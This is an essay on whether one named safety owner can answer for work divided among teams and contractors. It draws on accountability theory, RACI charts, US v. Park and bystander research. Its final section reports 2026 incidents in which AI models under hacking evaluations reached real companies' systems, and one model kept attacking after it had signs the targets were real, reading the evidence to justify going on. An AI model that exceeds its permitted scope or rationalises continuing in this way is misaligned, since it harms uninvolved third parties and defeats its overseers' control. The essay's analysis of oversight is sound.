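# Whether one named safety owner can be accountable for work split across teams and contractors

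## What a safety owner is and how the work comes to be divided

A safety owner is the one person whom an organisation names to answer for whether a system or an activity is safe. Airlines, builders, banks and armed forces make appointments of this kind under many titles, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to make them too. Where the same person also directs the work, the appointment is easy to understand. It is much less clear what it amounts to when other teams and contractors do most of the work and take their orders from somebody else. (A contractor is an outside organisation or person paid to do part of the work; a subcontractor works for a contractor.)

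Suppose an AI developer wants to know how well an unreleased model can break into computer networks. Its evaluation team writes the prompt that gives the model its task. Its security team sets the monitoring rules: what to log, and which behaviour should raise an alarm. An outside firm builds the evaluation environment, the computers and network on which the test runs, which should be isolated from real systems. The environment runs on a cloud company's machines and uses software packages that several other companies maintain. The developer's head of safety signs the approval form. The model then gets out through a network setting that an engineer at the outside firm left open, and it wrecks the records of a small, unrelated company.

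Everyone in this example can make a reasonable case that they are not the one accountable to the small company. The example is invented, though AI tests did reach real organisations' systems in 2026. The evaluation team told the model to attack only the targets inside the environment. The security team monitored what it had agreed to monitor. The outside firm built what the developer ordered, on software that half the industry uses. The head of safety approved the test based on documents that described a sealed network.

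People use "responsible", "accountable" and "in charge" interchangeably in everyday English, but the terms have different meanings here. A person is responsible if their job is to do a particular piece of the work, as the firm's engineer is for the network settings. A person is accountable if they must explain and justify the outcome to someone who can impose consequences. This definition follows the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor reports, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. The consequences must be possible, but they need not occur. A head of safety who files a monthly report that nobody can question or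 act on is therefore not accountable to anyone.

Authority is the recognised power to decide, inspect, spend or stop. In the example it belongs to yet another person, the manager at the outside firm who gives the engineer instructions. Bovens separates accountability from control, which he defines as having power over conduct. Control includes orders and budgets set beforehand, whereas account-giving comes afterwards. By definition, then, a person can be accountable for an outcome without having had any power over it. Whether it is fair to hold such a person to account is a separate dispute.

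### Four senses of "responsible"

Lawyers, engineers and philosophers also use "responsible" more broadly than it is defined above. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to find four separate claims in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

It can mean that A was a cause of O. This requires only that A's conduct was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for O. The engineer who left the setting open meets this test, and the people who wrote the prompt and the head of safety who signed the form very probably do too.

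It can mean that A's post carries certain tasks or duties, which Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. These include doing a piece of the work, as well as legal and moral duties such as taking care not to injure outsiders.

It can mean that A is legally liable. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that A owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Contracts give the small company little help. As Porter and colleagues note, contractual duties run only between the parties to the contract, with very limited exceptions, so the outside firm owes its promise of a sealed network to the developer.

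Lastly, it can mean that A is morally to blame. This requires that A was a cause, had a practical chance to act otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an ordinary standard of care. Porter and colleagues label this last condition "moral accountability". It differs from accountability as Bovens defines it, because a forum can summon and question someone and still find them blameless.

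The head of safety's appointment settles little about whether she is responsible in these senses. She holds the duty because the developer gave it to her, and she is arguably a cause of what happened. Whether she is liable depends on what the law expected of her and whether she did it. She is hardly to blame if she had no means of learning about the open setting. Porter and colleagues make the general point that a duty attached to a post is necessary for liability but never sufficient.

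They also offer criteria for assigning a role fairly. The duty should be clear and suit its context, the holder should have the ability and support to carry it out, and it should not conflict with their other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer whose task is to deliver on time when the product is not yet acceptably safe. A head of safety who also answers for the release date has the same conflict. One who cannot see into the outside firm's network lacks the necessary support, in this case authority.

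### Four powers

Authority comes in pieces, and an organisation can hand over one piece while keeping the rest.

Whoever has the power to decide chooses whether the test goes ahead, which model it uses and which safeguards are in place. A head of safety lacks that power if the product chief sets the date and only asks for her opinion.

The power to inspect lets the safety owner examine the logs, network settings and engineers' notes directly. If the contract entitles the developer only to a summary report, she sees only what the outside firm chose to write down. She may have no right to see anything at the cloud company, which is one tier further away.

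A safety owner's power to spend matters because safeguards cost money. If she finds that the network needs a second barrier but the money has to come from the security team's budget, she can only request it, and her request competes with every other request on that team's list.

The power to stop is the authority to halt work at once, without first getting anyone's agreement. Someone who has to persuade a committee has a useful say in whether to stop, but not the power to stop, because the work continues during the discussion.

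A company can grant all of these powers on paper without making any of them usable. Nominal authority is power that a document gives, whether or not its holder can use it. For example, the developer's policy might entitle the head of safety to end any test, while only the outside firm's night staff can shut the machines down, and they don't know her name and have their own manager. The powers also depend on each other. Someone who can stop a test but not inspect it won't know when to stop it, and someone who can inspect but not spend money will mostly find faults without being able to pay for repairs.

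US aviation law explicitly requires the person accountable for safety to have authority over the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2015), in its current wording, requires airlines, charter operators and many aircraft manufacturers to identify an "accountable executive". This person must be the final authority over the certified operations, control the money and staff for them, and retain ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. A safety director with no budget would not qualify. These powers cover only the company's own operations. When the company finds a hazard that an outside party could deal with, it must notify that party, which gives it much less control than the power to give orders.

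### The responsibility chart

Most organisations that divide work record the division, usually in a RACI chart, a grid with tasks down the side and posts along the top. The letters stand for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Smith and Erwin define these roles in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a practitioners' guide. The responsible person does the task, and there can be several. The accountable person is ultimately answerable for it and holds yes-or-no authority and a veto. Those consulted give their views before the decision, and those informed hear about it afterwards.

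Smith and Erwin's first rule is that every task has exactly one accountable person. The University of Washington's *RACI Instructions* (2024) explains that two accountable people may get in each other's way, and that with none, nobody takes final responsibility. NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix* is slightly less strict, saying that a task should "normally" have one.

A chart for the invented test might look like this.

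| Task | Evaluation lead | Security lead | Outside firm's manager | Software suppliers | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the prompt | A, R | C | I | | C |
| Set the monitoring rules | C | A, R | C | | I |
| Build the environment | C | C | A, R | | I |
| Maintain the underlying software | | I | I | A, R | |
| Approve the test | R | C | C | | A |

The chart follows the rule, with one A in each row. Anyone can see whom to ask about the monitoring rules. Its columns list posts rather than names, so it stays valid when staff change. Smith and Erwin expressly allow columns for suppliers. Drawing up the chart also makes people have an argument early that they would otherwise have after something breaks.

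But the grid has no row for "harm to a stranger". It assigns accountability task by task, and the harm in the example came from the combination of a prompt that was harmless inside a sealed network and a setting that was harmless as long as nothing tried to get out. Each task had an accountable person, but nobody was accountable for how the tasks fit together. The developer could add a row for "the test as a whole is safe" and mark the head of safety as accountable (A) for it. Naming a safety owner amounts to exactly that, and it doesn't give her the means to do the job.

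Smith and Erwin recognise this in one of their closing guidelines, "Authority must accompany accountability". But a chart doesn't show whether the person who drew it followed that guideline, because an A looks the same either way. UConn's *The Benefits of RACI Charting* (2017) lists the complaint "I have the responsibility, but not the authority to get the job done" among the signs that an organisation needs a chart. A chart will make the complaint visible, but resolving it requires changing someone's powers.

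A single safety owner is also hard to reconcile with the standard charting advice, which is to spread accountability out by pushing it down to the lowest feasible level. The University of Washington warns of a bottleneck when one person holds every A (accountable) role.

McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* goes further, arguing that the charts often make things worse because too many people end up with a vote or a veto and nobody can tell who decides. McKinsey is a consultancy recommending its own alternative to RACI, and the one figure it cites, that 80 percent of organisations report struggles with decision making, isn't about RACI. *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, from the University of Michigan's Ross business school, attributes the failures to teams that apply such frameworks wrongly. Michigan's explanation fits RACI as written better, since Smith and Erwin plainly give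 the decision to the person marked A. But charts go out of date. An article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership describes the typical output of these tools as "static, neglected spreadsheets", and an old chart can send a worried engineer to a post that no longer exists.

### Why organisations split the work

Skill and cost are two reasons a developer divides the work despite the trouble it causes. People who train AI models are seldom also experts in building imitation corporate networks, and a firm that builds them all year will usually do it better. A developer that needs such a network for a few weeks at a time also saves money by renting one.

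Work is also divided to keep testing independent. A team that has spent a year on a model has reasons to want it to pass, so an outsider's result is more credible. Assurance means evidence that work meets its safety requirements, checked by someone who didn't do the work, so it requires at least two parties. This makes it less attractive to solve the accountability problem by putting everyone under the safety owner's command, because a test loses much of its value when the tester takes orders from the person whose work is being tested.

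Teams usually combine their work in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the test, the main claim would be that the model cannot harm anything outside the environment. To support it, the outside firm would provide evidence that the network is sealed, the security team that an alarm would catch an attempt to leave, and the evaluation team that the prompt gives the model no reason to try. The argument holds only if all these claims are true of the same test on the same day. If the outside firm changes a setting after writing its part, the document will look as complete as it did before, so somebody has to keep checking the whole safety case against the actual test setup.

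The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone to account for harm when many people each contributed a little to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and his *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extends it to large organisations in general, including oil companies and banks. The problem gets worse over time because, as Bovens observes, committee members inherit rules, add some of their own and leave before anyone finds out whether the rules worked. An organisation's conduct therefore comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

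Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign accountability. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for the whole, or each individual for their own contribution. A named safety owner most resembles the person at the top, as when a minister answers to parliament for a department. But a minister can call the department's officials to account, whereas a safety owner is often outside the chain of command, and the contractors have their own chains. Thompson thinks that answers based on hierarchy distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask what each person caused and willed. That is fairer, but the small company then has to work out who did what inside half a dozen firms.

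People faced with that labour tend to go after whoever is easiest to reach. In Porter and colleagues' main example, an uncrewed ship with salt-covered cameras hits another vessel. The claimants are tempted to pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the failure of the ship's AI software back to a person is much harder. The paper's real-world example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues call someone in her position a "liability sink". They focus on operators close to the machine, but a safety owner with a title and no powers could also become a liability sink, because her name is on the form.

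### Five questions for any appointment

People can usually find out the facts that determine whether a safety owner is more than a name on a chart. They can ask the same questions in an AI laboratory, a shipyard or a bank.

1. Whom did the organisation name, and to answer for what? An appointment to approve tests carries a power to decide; an appointment to advise on them does not.
2. What could that person inspect, including the work of contractors and subcontractors?
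3. What could they stop, at once and in practice?
4. Who held the budget for making the work safer?
5. By what standard did others judge them afterwards? One standard is the outcome alone. Another is the reasonable-steps test, which asks whether the person did what one could reasonably expect of someone in their post. British shipping law has a version of it. As Porter and colleagues describe the rule, when a ship breaks the international collision regulations, whoever is responsible for its conduct may be guilty of an offence unless they can show that they "took all reasonable precautions" to avoid committing it.

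## Can someone answer for work they do not control?

People who object to naming one safety owner for divided work usually argue that it is unfair.

1. It is fair to hold a person accountable only for what they could control.
2. The owner of divided work does not control the parts that other people do.
3. So it is not fair to hold the owner accountable for the whole.

The conclusion follows only if "control" means the same thing in both premises. Much of the disagreement is about how much control a person must have before others can fairly judge them, and how much control a safety owner has over people who don't work for her.

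### Whether fairness requires control

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, excuses people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance, much as Porter and colleagues do. The head of safety in the hypothetical AI test can therefore plead that she did not know about the open setting.

Thompson also has a practical reason for tying penalties to conduct. People are less likely to change their behaviour when they are penalised for things they could not reasonably regard as their own doing. If the developer dismisses its head of safety whenever an outside engineer makes a mistake, its next head of safety learns that the job is risky but nothing about network settings.

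Governments have long attached accountability to an office. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes how an organisation's leaders answer for its systemic errors, as a minister does to parliament. Parliament doesn't assume that the minister handled the matter personally. She accepted that accountability when she took office, and she has to find out what happened and explain it to parliament.

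Making someone answer for work she does not control is easier to justify when it means explaining what happened than when it means punishment. The developer can fairly require its head of safety to investigate the open setting and report to the small company, even if she had no part in it, provided she can get the facts. Fining or dismissing her needs a further justification. Thompson noted a drawback of the ministerial model in 1980. A leader who publicly accepts full responsibility often suffers very little for it, but her statement reassures the public and cuts short any inquiry into the other people involved. A safety owner's apology could likewise cut short an inquiry into whoever wrote the outside firm's contract.

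### The president of Acme Markets

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can go well beyond requiring an explanation and convict senior people of food and drug offences they neither took part in nor knew about. The best-known statement of the doctrine is Chief Justice Burger's (1975) opinion in *United States v. Park*, written for six of the Supreme Court's nine justices.

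John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings around the basement and a gnawed hole in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He spoke to the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would correct the problems. The inspectors returned in March and found that conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

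Prosecutors charged Acme and Park with five counts each. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive than they were doing. Under cross-examination, he agreed that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company". The jury convicted him on every count, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

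An appeal court overturned Park's conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict without finding any "wrongful action" by Park himself. The Supreme Court reinstated it. Burger held that prosecutors make a sufficient initial case by showing that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He thought this standard was demanding but fair, because the public has no way to check a warehouse and the officers took their positions voluntarily. The Court had largely taken this position in 1943, when it upheld the conviction of a drug company's president, Dotterweich, although the jury had been unable to agree about the company.

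Burger nevertheless kept a version of the control requirement. The food and drug law does not require the "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park's lawyers never asked for a jury instruction on the point, and Burger left open whether the evidence would have justified one. But he hinted at the answer in a footnote, saying that even if no president could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, it did not follow that he couldn't deal with elementary hygiene in 16 warehouses.

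The letter about Philadelphia hurt Park's defence most. Relying on good subordinates is ordinarily a decent excuse, but Park knew from the letter that his arrangements had already failed once. Apart from the division head, the same people handled sanitation in both cities. Burger ruled that the jury could hear about the letter. On this view, Park failed by leaving his system of delegation unchanged after he had reason to doubt it.

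Three justices dissented. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with much of Burger's account of the law, which he read as describing negligence, but said the trial judge had not given the jury that standard. He wrote that the judge had in effect told jurors to convict Park if they thought he should be held accountable, which was a tautology. Stewart wanted juries to find at least ordinary negligence before convicting anyone, particularly because a first offence could bring a year in prison and a second three years.

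The case shows that a court can hold an officer to account for a violation even if he did not take part in it or know of it. It is much weaker support for punishing a safety owner who has no powers, because Park could give orders to everyone who worked in the Baltimore warehouse and could change the system they worked under. If an independent storage company had run the building with its own managers, under a contract that allowed no inspections, he could have argued far more convincingly that he was powerless.

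### Control without command

Most safety owners are closer to that second situation. The developer's head of safety cannot instruct the outside firm's engineer, and she may not be able to instruct her own employer's security team. Thompson sees a similar mismatch among people who might have fixed a badly designed organisation. Some knew about the defects but lacked the power to fix them, while others had the power but did not know, though often they should have. He also doubts that the blame due to each individual can ever add up to the full harm of a large disaster. An owner who answered for all of that harm would therefore take on some blame that belongs to no one.

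Philosophers disagree about that shortfall. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call such claims about joint action "too quick". Thompson himself shrinks the shortfall by describing the outcome more narrowly. It is hard to name one person who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but much easier to find the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the invented test, many people contributed to the small company's loss, but only a few could have arranged a test of the network barrier after the last change of settings. The head of safety was probably one of them.

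A safety owner can exercise control without giving orders. Before the work starts, she may help choose the outside firm and can ask how its earlier environments held up. She can press for a contract that requires the firm to report every settings change and lets the developer's staff examine the network. The day before the test, she can send someone to try to get out of the environment. If the firm refuses access, she can refuse to sign the approval form. She can do all this without knowing in advance which engineer will make which mistake. Thompson holds that some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions, and a careless mistake in a network setting is surely one of them.

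Indirect control has limits, though. There may be only one firm that can build the environment in time, or someone else may have signed the contract a year before she arrived. Refusing to let a test run does not repair a network, and each refusal loses her some goodwill with colleagues who are waiting for results.

The argument against naming an owner confuses direct command over other people's work with the power to prevent harm. It may well be fair to hold someone accountable only if they had some real power to prevent the harm, and a safety owner may well lack direct command. But an owner with good inspection rights and a usable veto has power to prevent harm even without command. The argument does succeed against appointments that come with neither inspection rights nor a veto.

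Thompson's own remedy changes what the named person answers for. He would have organisations appoint overseers to monitor their structure and make or recommend changes. If a failure then occurs because many people each did a little wrong, the overseers can still be to blame for neglecting the structure. He warns that adding this duty to existing job descriptions isn't enough, because overseers need independence, information and no conflicting task. The US agency that policed offshore drilling before the 2010 spill had such a conflict, because it also had the job of promoting drilling. Under Thompson's remedy, the head of safety would answer for whether someone checks how the prompt, the monitoring and the network fit together, and the engineer would still answer for the setting. Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility*, likewise prefers individual accountability to the three other models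 he considers, but only if individuals have the chance to behave responsibly.

### When companies widen accountability on purpose

Management accountants have a version of the first premise called the "controllability principle", under which a company should judge managers only on what they control. Robert Simons of Harvard Business School distinguishes a manager's span of control from their span of accountability, which the principle would keep equal. The span of control covers the resources the manager commands, such as staff and money, while the span of accountability covers the results by which the company judges the manager.

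Simons (2010), in *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation*, compared what people were accountable for with what they controlled across 102 field studies. The two matched closely in only a few tasks and functions. In most situations, people were accountable for more than they controlled. strategy+business' *Broader Reach, More Innovation* reports that this was true in 70 percent of the organisations studied. Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap" and thinks senior managers create it deliberately. Someone who must deliver more than their own staff can produce has to find new methods and win help from other departments. In one of his cases, an investment bank stopped judging its group heads on narrow measures of transaction volume and made them accountable for winning business and for profitability, so that they would have to innovate.

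The gap is common, but that doesn't show that it works. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) describes a success at the German company Henkel, whose senior managers deliberately misaligned the spans of control and accountability between 2008 and 2013. By the end of that period, Henkel led Germany's blue-chip index in stock returns. But it had also adopted a new strategy, and the paper credits structure and culture along with the management controls, so the gap's contribution is unclear.

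Simons thinks some wide gaps are unhealthy. Putri (2017) describes his tool for checking a job's design, which adds spans of influence and support to those of control and accountability. Simons's 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Designing High-Performance Jobs*, explains that accountability and the need to influence others create a demand for resources, while control and support from colleagues supply them. A job fails when demand exceeds supply, so wide accountability with little control can work only where other people are willing to help. Elided Branches' *Entrepreneurial Gap* (2015), a practitioner's blog post, adds that the gap turns toxic when colleagues have conflicting goals and compete for the same resources, because the best political players then tend to win.

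A safety owner who depends on contractors can easily end up accountable for work she does not control. The contractors' engineers work for another company, and their manager may care most about delivering on time. If they choose not to help, she needs a contractual right to inspect and stop their work. Her failure may also harm a stranger who had no part in the arrangement, whereas a sales manager who cannot win cooperation misses a target and tries again next quarter.

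### What experiments add

Naming one person may be worthwhile even if the fairness question stays open, because people in groups tend to leave things to each other. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put New York University students in separate rooms to talk about college life over an intercom. Each student then heard a recording of what seemed to be another participant having a seizure and asking for help. Some students thought they were the only listener, and others thought one or four other people could also hear.

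Among students who believed they were alone with the victim, 85 percent reported the emergency before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent among those who believed four were. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The three groups totaled only 52 students. Many who failed to act were visibly distressed, so Darley and Latané rejected indifference as the explanation. They proposed that responsibility had diffused, with each student able to suppose that somebody else was already getting help.

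Later work supports a smaller and less uniform effect. Peter Fischer and colleagues, in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), pooled studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise clear danger faster and other bystanders can help them face it.

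None of this directly tests the effect of giving somebody the job. Thomas Moriarty's *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975) came closer. On a New York beach, one of his assistants left a radio on a blanket and a second assistant stole it. When the first assistant had asked a nearby sunbather to watch the things, 95 percent of sunbathers tried to stop the thief, compared with 20 percent when the assistant had only made small talk. But the sunbather could see the radio and was a few steps away from the thief. The experiment is good evidence for naming someone who can see a problem and intervene, but it didn't test what happens when the named person can do neither.

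Once someone has the job, how others judge them affects how they think. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves judgement only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how the decision was reached than how it turned out. People who already know what the audience wants tend to drift towards it, and those who learn only after committing themselves that they must explain tend to spend their effort defending what they did.

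In one of the clearer comparisons of process and outcome accountability, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had students put marketing money into one of two products, told them that the chosen product had done badly, and asked them to allocate more. Students who expected to be judged on how well they made their decisions put less into the failing product than students who expected to be judged on the results. Being judged on results seems to have made it harder to admit a mistake. A safety owner would be in a similar position if she came to doubt a test she had already approved.

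These results suggest the direction of the effects in organisations, but very little about their size. Darley and Latané's students were strangers facing a single emergency that lasted minutes. Employees know each other, have careers to protect, and may see only part of a problem that nobody has yet recognised as an emergency. They may also stay silent to obey a manager or keep a customer, pressures that no intercom experiment includes. Laboratory audiences judge a student's reasoning once, without lawyers involved, while a company that judges process year after year may teach its staff to produce flawless paperwork.

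### The scapegoat problem

Having a named owner can shield everyone else from blame after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described much the same risk as the "liability sink". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

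Later writers have applied Elish's idea to the Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, that killed Elaine Herzberg. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its self-driving system was in control. The Board gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

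Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Htin recounts in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the company settled with the victim's family, while the driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

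The driver bore some responsibility, since she had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Htin points out that people watching a mostly reliable machine predictably lose attention, and Uber had set up a job that depended on their staying attentive. He argues that a regulator who requires a task that humans cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. He sees a similar trap for social workers who use predictive software in child-welfare cases. Others blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, or for the discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

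In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which the human's only influence on a machine's output is to let the machine continue or halt it. People in this passive role may be especially prone to fatigue, to trusting the machine too much, or to lacking the courage to halt it. A head of safety who can only sign or withhold an approval form has much the same job. The paper also draws on earlier work that gives four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. Chiodo and colleagues attribute some faults to the process rather than the overseer, including too little power, late notification and unrealistic expectations.

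The reasonable-steps test answers much of the scapegoat objection because whoever applies it must consider the job as well as the person who holds it. British regulators already apply such a test to senior bankers. Under this test, the engineer would remain responsible for the engineer's slip, and the head of safety would be judged on whether she asked for an independent check of the network, whether she reported that the contract gave her no access, and whether she signed anyway. Stewart's dissent in *Park* supports a similar test, since negligence also depends on what a careful person would have done.

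This test of the owner's conduct can still go wrong in two ways. Htin warns that in AI cases, where experts often cannot reconstruct how the system failed, judges may infer from the accident that a precaution was missing. They would then be judging the owner by the outcome instead of her conduct. An owner can also game the test by sending a warning memo every month and never refusing anything, so a judge has to ask what she did when nobody acted on the memos.

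A safety owner with no powers may easily pass the reasonable-steps test because there was so little she could reasonably have done, and then nobody answers to the small company. The sensible response is to apply the same standard to the executive who created the post, who could reasonably have given the head of safety access to the network and a working way to halt the test.

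## One test contractor, several AI developers: the Irregular incidents of 2026

The invented test in the earlier sections closely resembles a real case. In 2026, four AI developers disclosed hacking incidents that happened while the same contractor, Irregular, was helping to test their models. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company formerly known as Pattern Labs. Developers hire it to find out how well an unreleased model can break into computer networks, so that they know which safeguards the model needs. Irregular builds the imitation networks and fictional companies for these tests. According to its August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job involves at least thousands of runs and typically takes 48 to 72 hours.

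### What the developers reported

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the fullest account. It looked for incidents only after its rival OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had escaped from a different test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all the company's cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three incidents by Friday. On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims. It could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

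The three incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April. In each run the model had a "capture the flag" task, which was to break into a machine on a practice network and find hidden text. In four runs the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran, and it used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, a model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

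On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for an outside investigator. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, and the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

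Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used credentials for that site. Meta confirmed its own case in the first week of August, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* later named Google as another developer involved.

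A shared contractor creates a difficulty that the invented test did not have. Anthropic could search its own transcripts, but not OpenAI's or Meta's. Only Irregular could see that several customers had the same problem. When The Record asked whether there were others, a spokesperson said the company could not "go into further details". So even a diligent head of safety at one developer could answer only for that developer's runs, and somebody at Irregular would have to answer for the environment as a whole.

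Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, comes closest to being a named safety owner. At a technology event in London, he blamed the incidents on human error and time pressure. People there could question him but had little power to impose consequences. Irregular's customers could impose them by taking their business elsewhere, but OpenAI thanked Irregular for its partnership, and Anthropic said it looked forward to further joint work.

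### The prompt and the network

Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Irregular's machines did have access. According to Anthropic, neither company knew this until the July review.

The prompt would have been accurate on a sealed network. An open network isn't necessarily a mistake, since Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Combining the two was dangerous because the prompt gave the model a reason to treat any real company it found as part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Irregular says the instructions in the scenario with the matching company name included the target's internal addresses, but listing those addresses didn't rule out other systems. In those runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and then found the real company online.

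Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the companies and, further down the same post, to a "misconfiguration". Lahav combined the two as "a misunderstanding due to an error". A misunderstanding and a misconfiguration could be quite different failures. If both companies had agreed on a sealed network and an engineer set it up wrongly, Irregular made the mistake, and a test of the connection would have caught it. If they had never properly agreed, the engineer may have followed the instructions exactly, and the fault lies with whoever should have written the specification and had both sides confirm it. Irregular's remedies cover both possibilities, since it promises better checks on its environments and a clearer process for "documenting and aligning on each challenge's setup". Neither company appears to have published the contract or the specification, so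 an outsider cannot tell which failure occurred.

Anthropic has also changed its view of how much the models contributed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. By September its researchers had rerun the models from points partway through the original transcripts, with some of the evidence altered. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, mostly kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning they read the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

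This affects how to divide the blame, because Irregular had no part in training Claude. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and it is probably right. But the open network and the model's conduct can both be causes in the sense that Porter and colleagues describe.

### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

In its July post, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless post-mortem, a practice from software engineering, investigators look for weaknesses in the system and avoid blaming individuals, so that the people involved will speak frankly about what they did.

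The commitment is useful because it removes an excuse for delay. Anthropic changed how it runs tests without waiting to settle its share of the fault with Irregular. But the commitment covers only "the fixes", and the words "as if" leave open whether the responsibility was Anthropic's alone. The company accepted the job of repair without conceding that it was at fault or owed the victims compensation, although it said it was working with the two victims it had reached to put things right.

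Liability would depend partly on where a victim sued. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but leaves them other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In a Californian case, Anthropic and Irregular could therefore each argue that the other was at fault. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the claim, such as negligence. AB 316 doesn't require either company to name a safety owner.

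In its July post, Anthropic did not name an individual who should have confirmed that the network was closed, or one who is now in charge of the repairs. Blameless investigation is a good reason to leave out the first name, because an engineer who expects to be named in a press release will be slower to report the next open connection. That reason does not apply to the person in charge of the repairs, since naming them assigns future work and no blame for the past.

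### Who could have done what

The table below divides the Anthropic tests into six tasks. It covers only Anthropic's incidents because they have the most detailed public record. "Not public" means the companies did not clarify the point in their main statements.

| Task | Who could do it | Publicly named as doing it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
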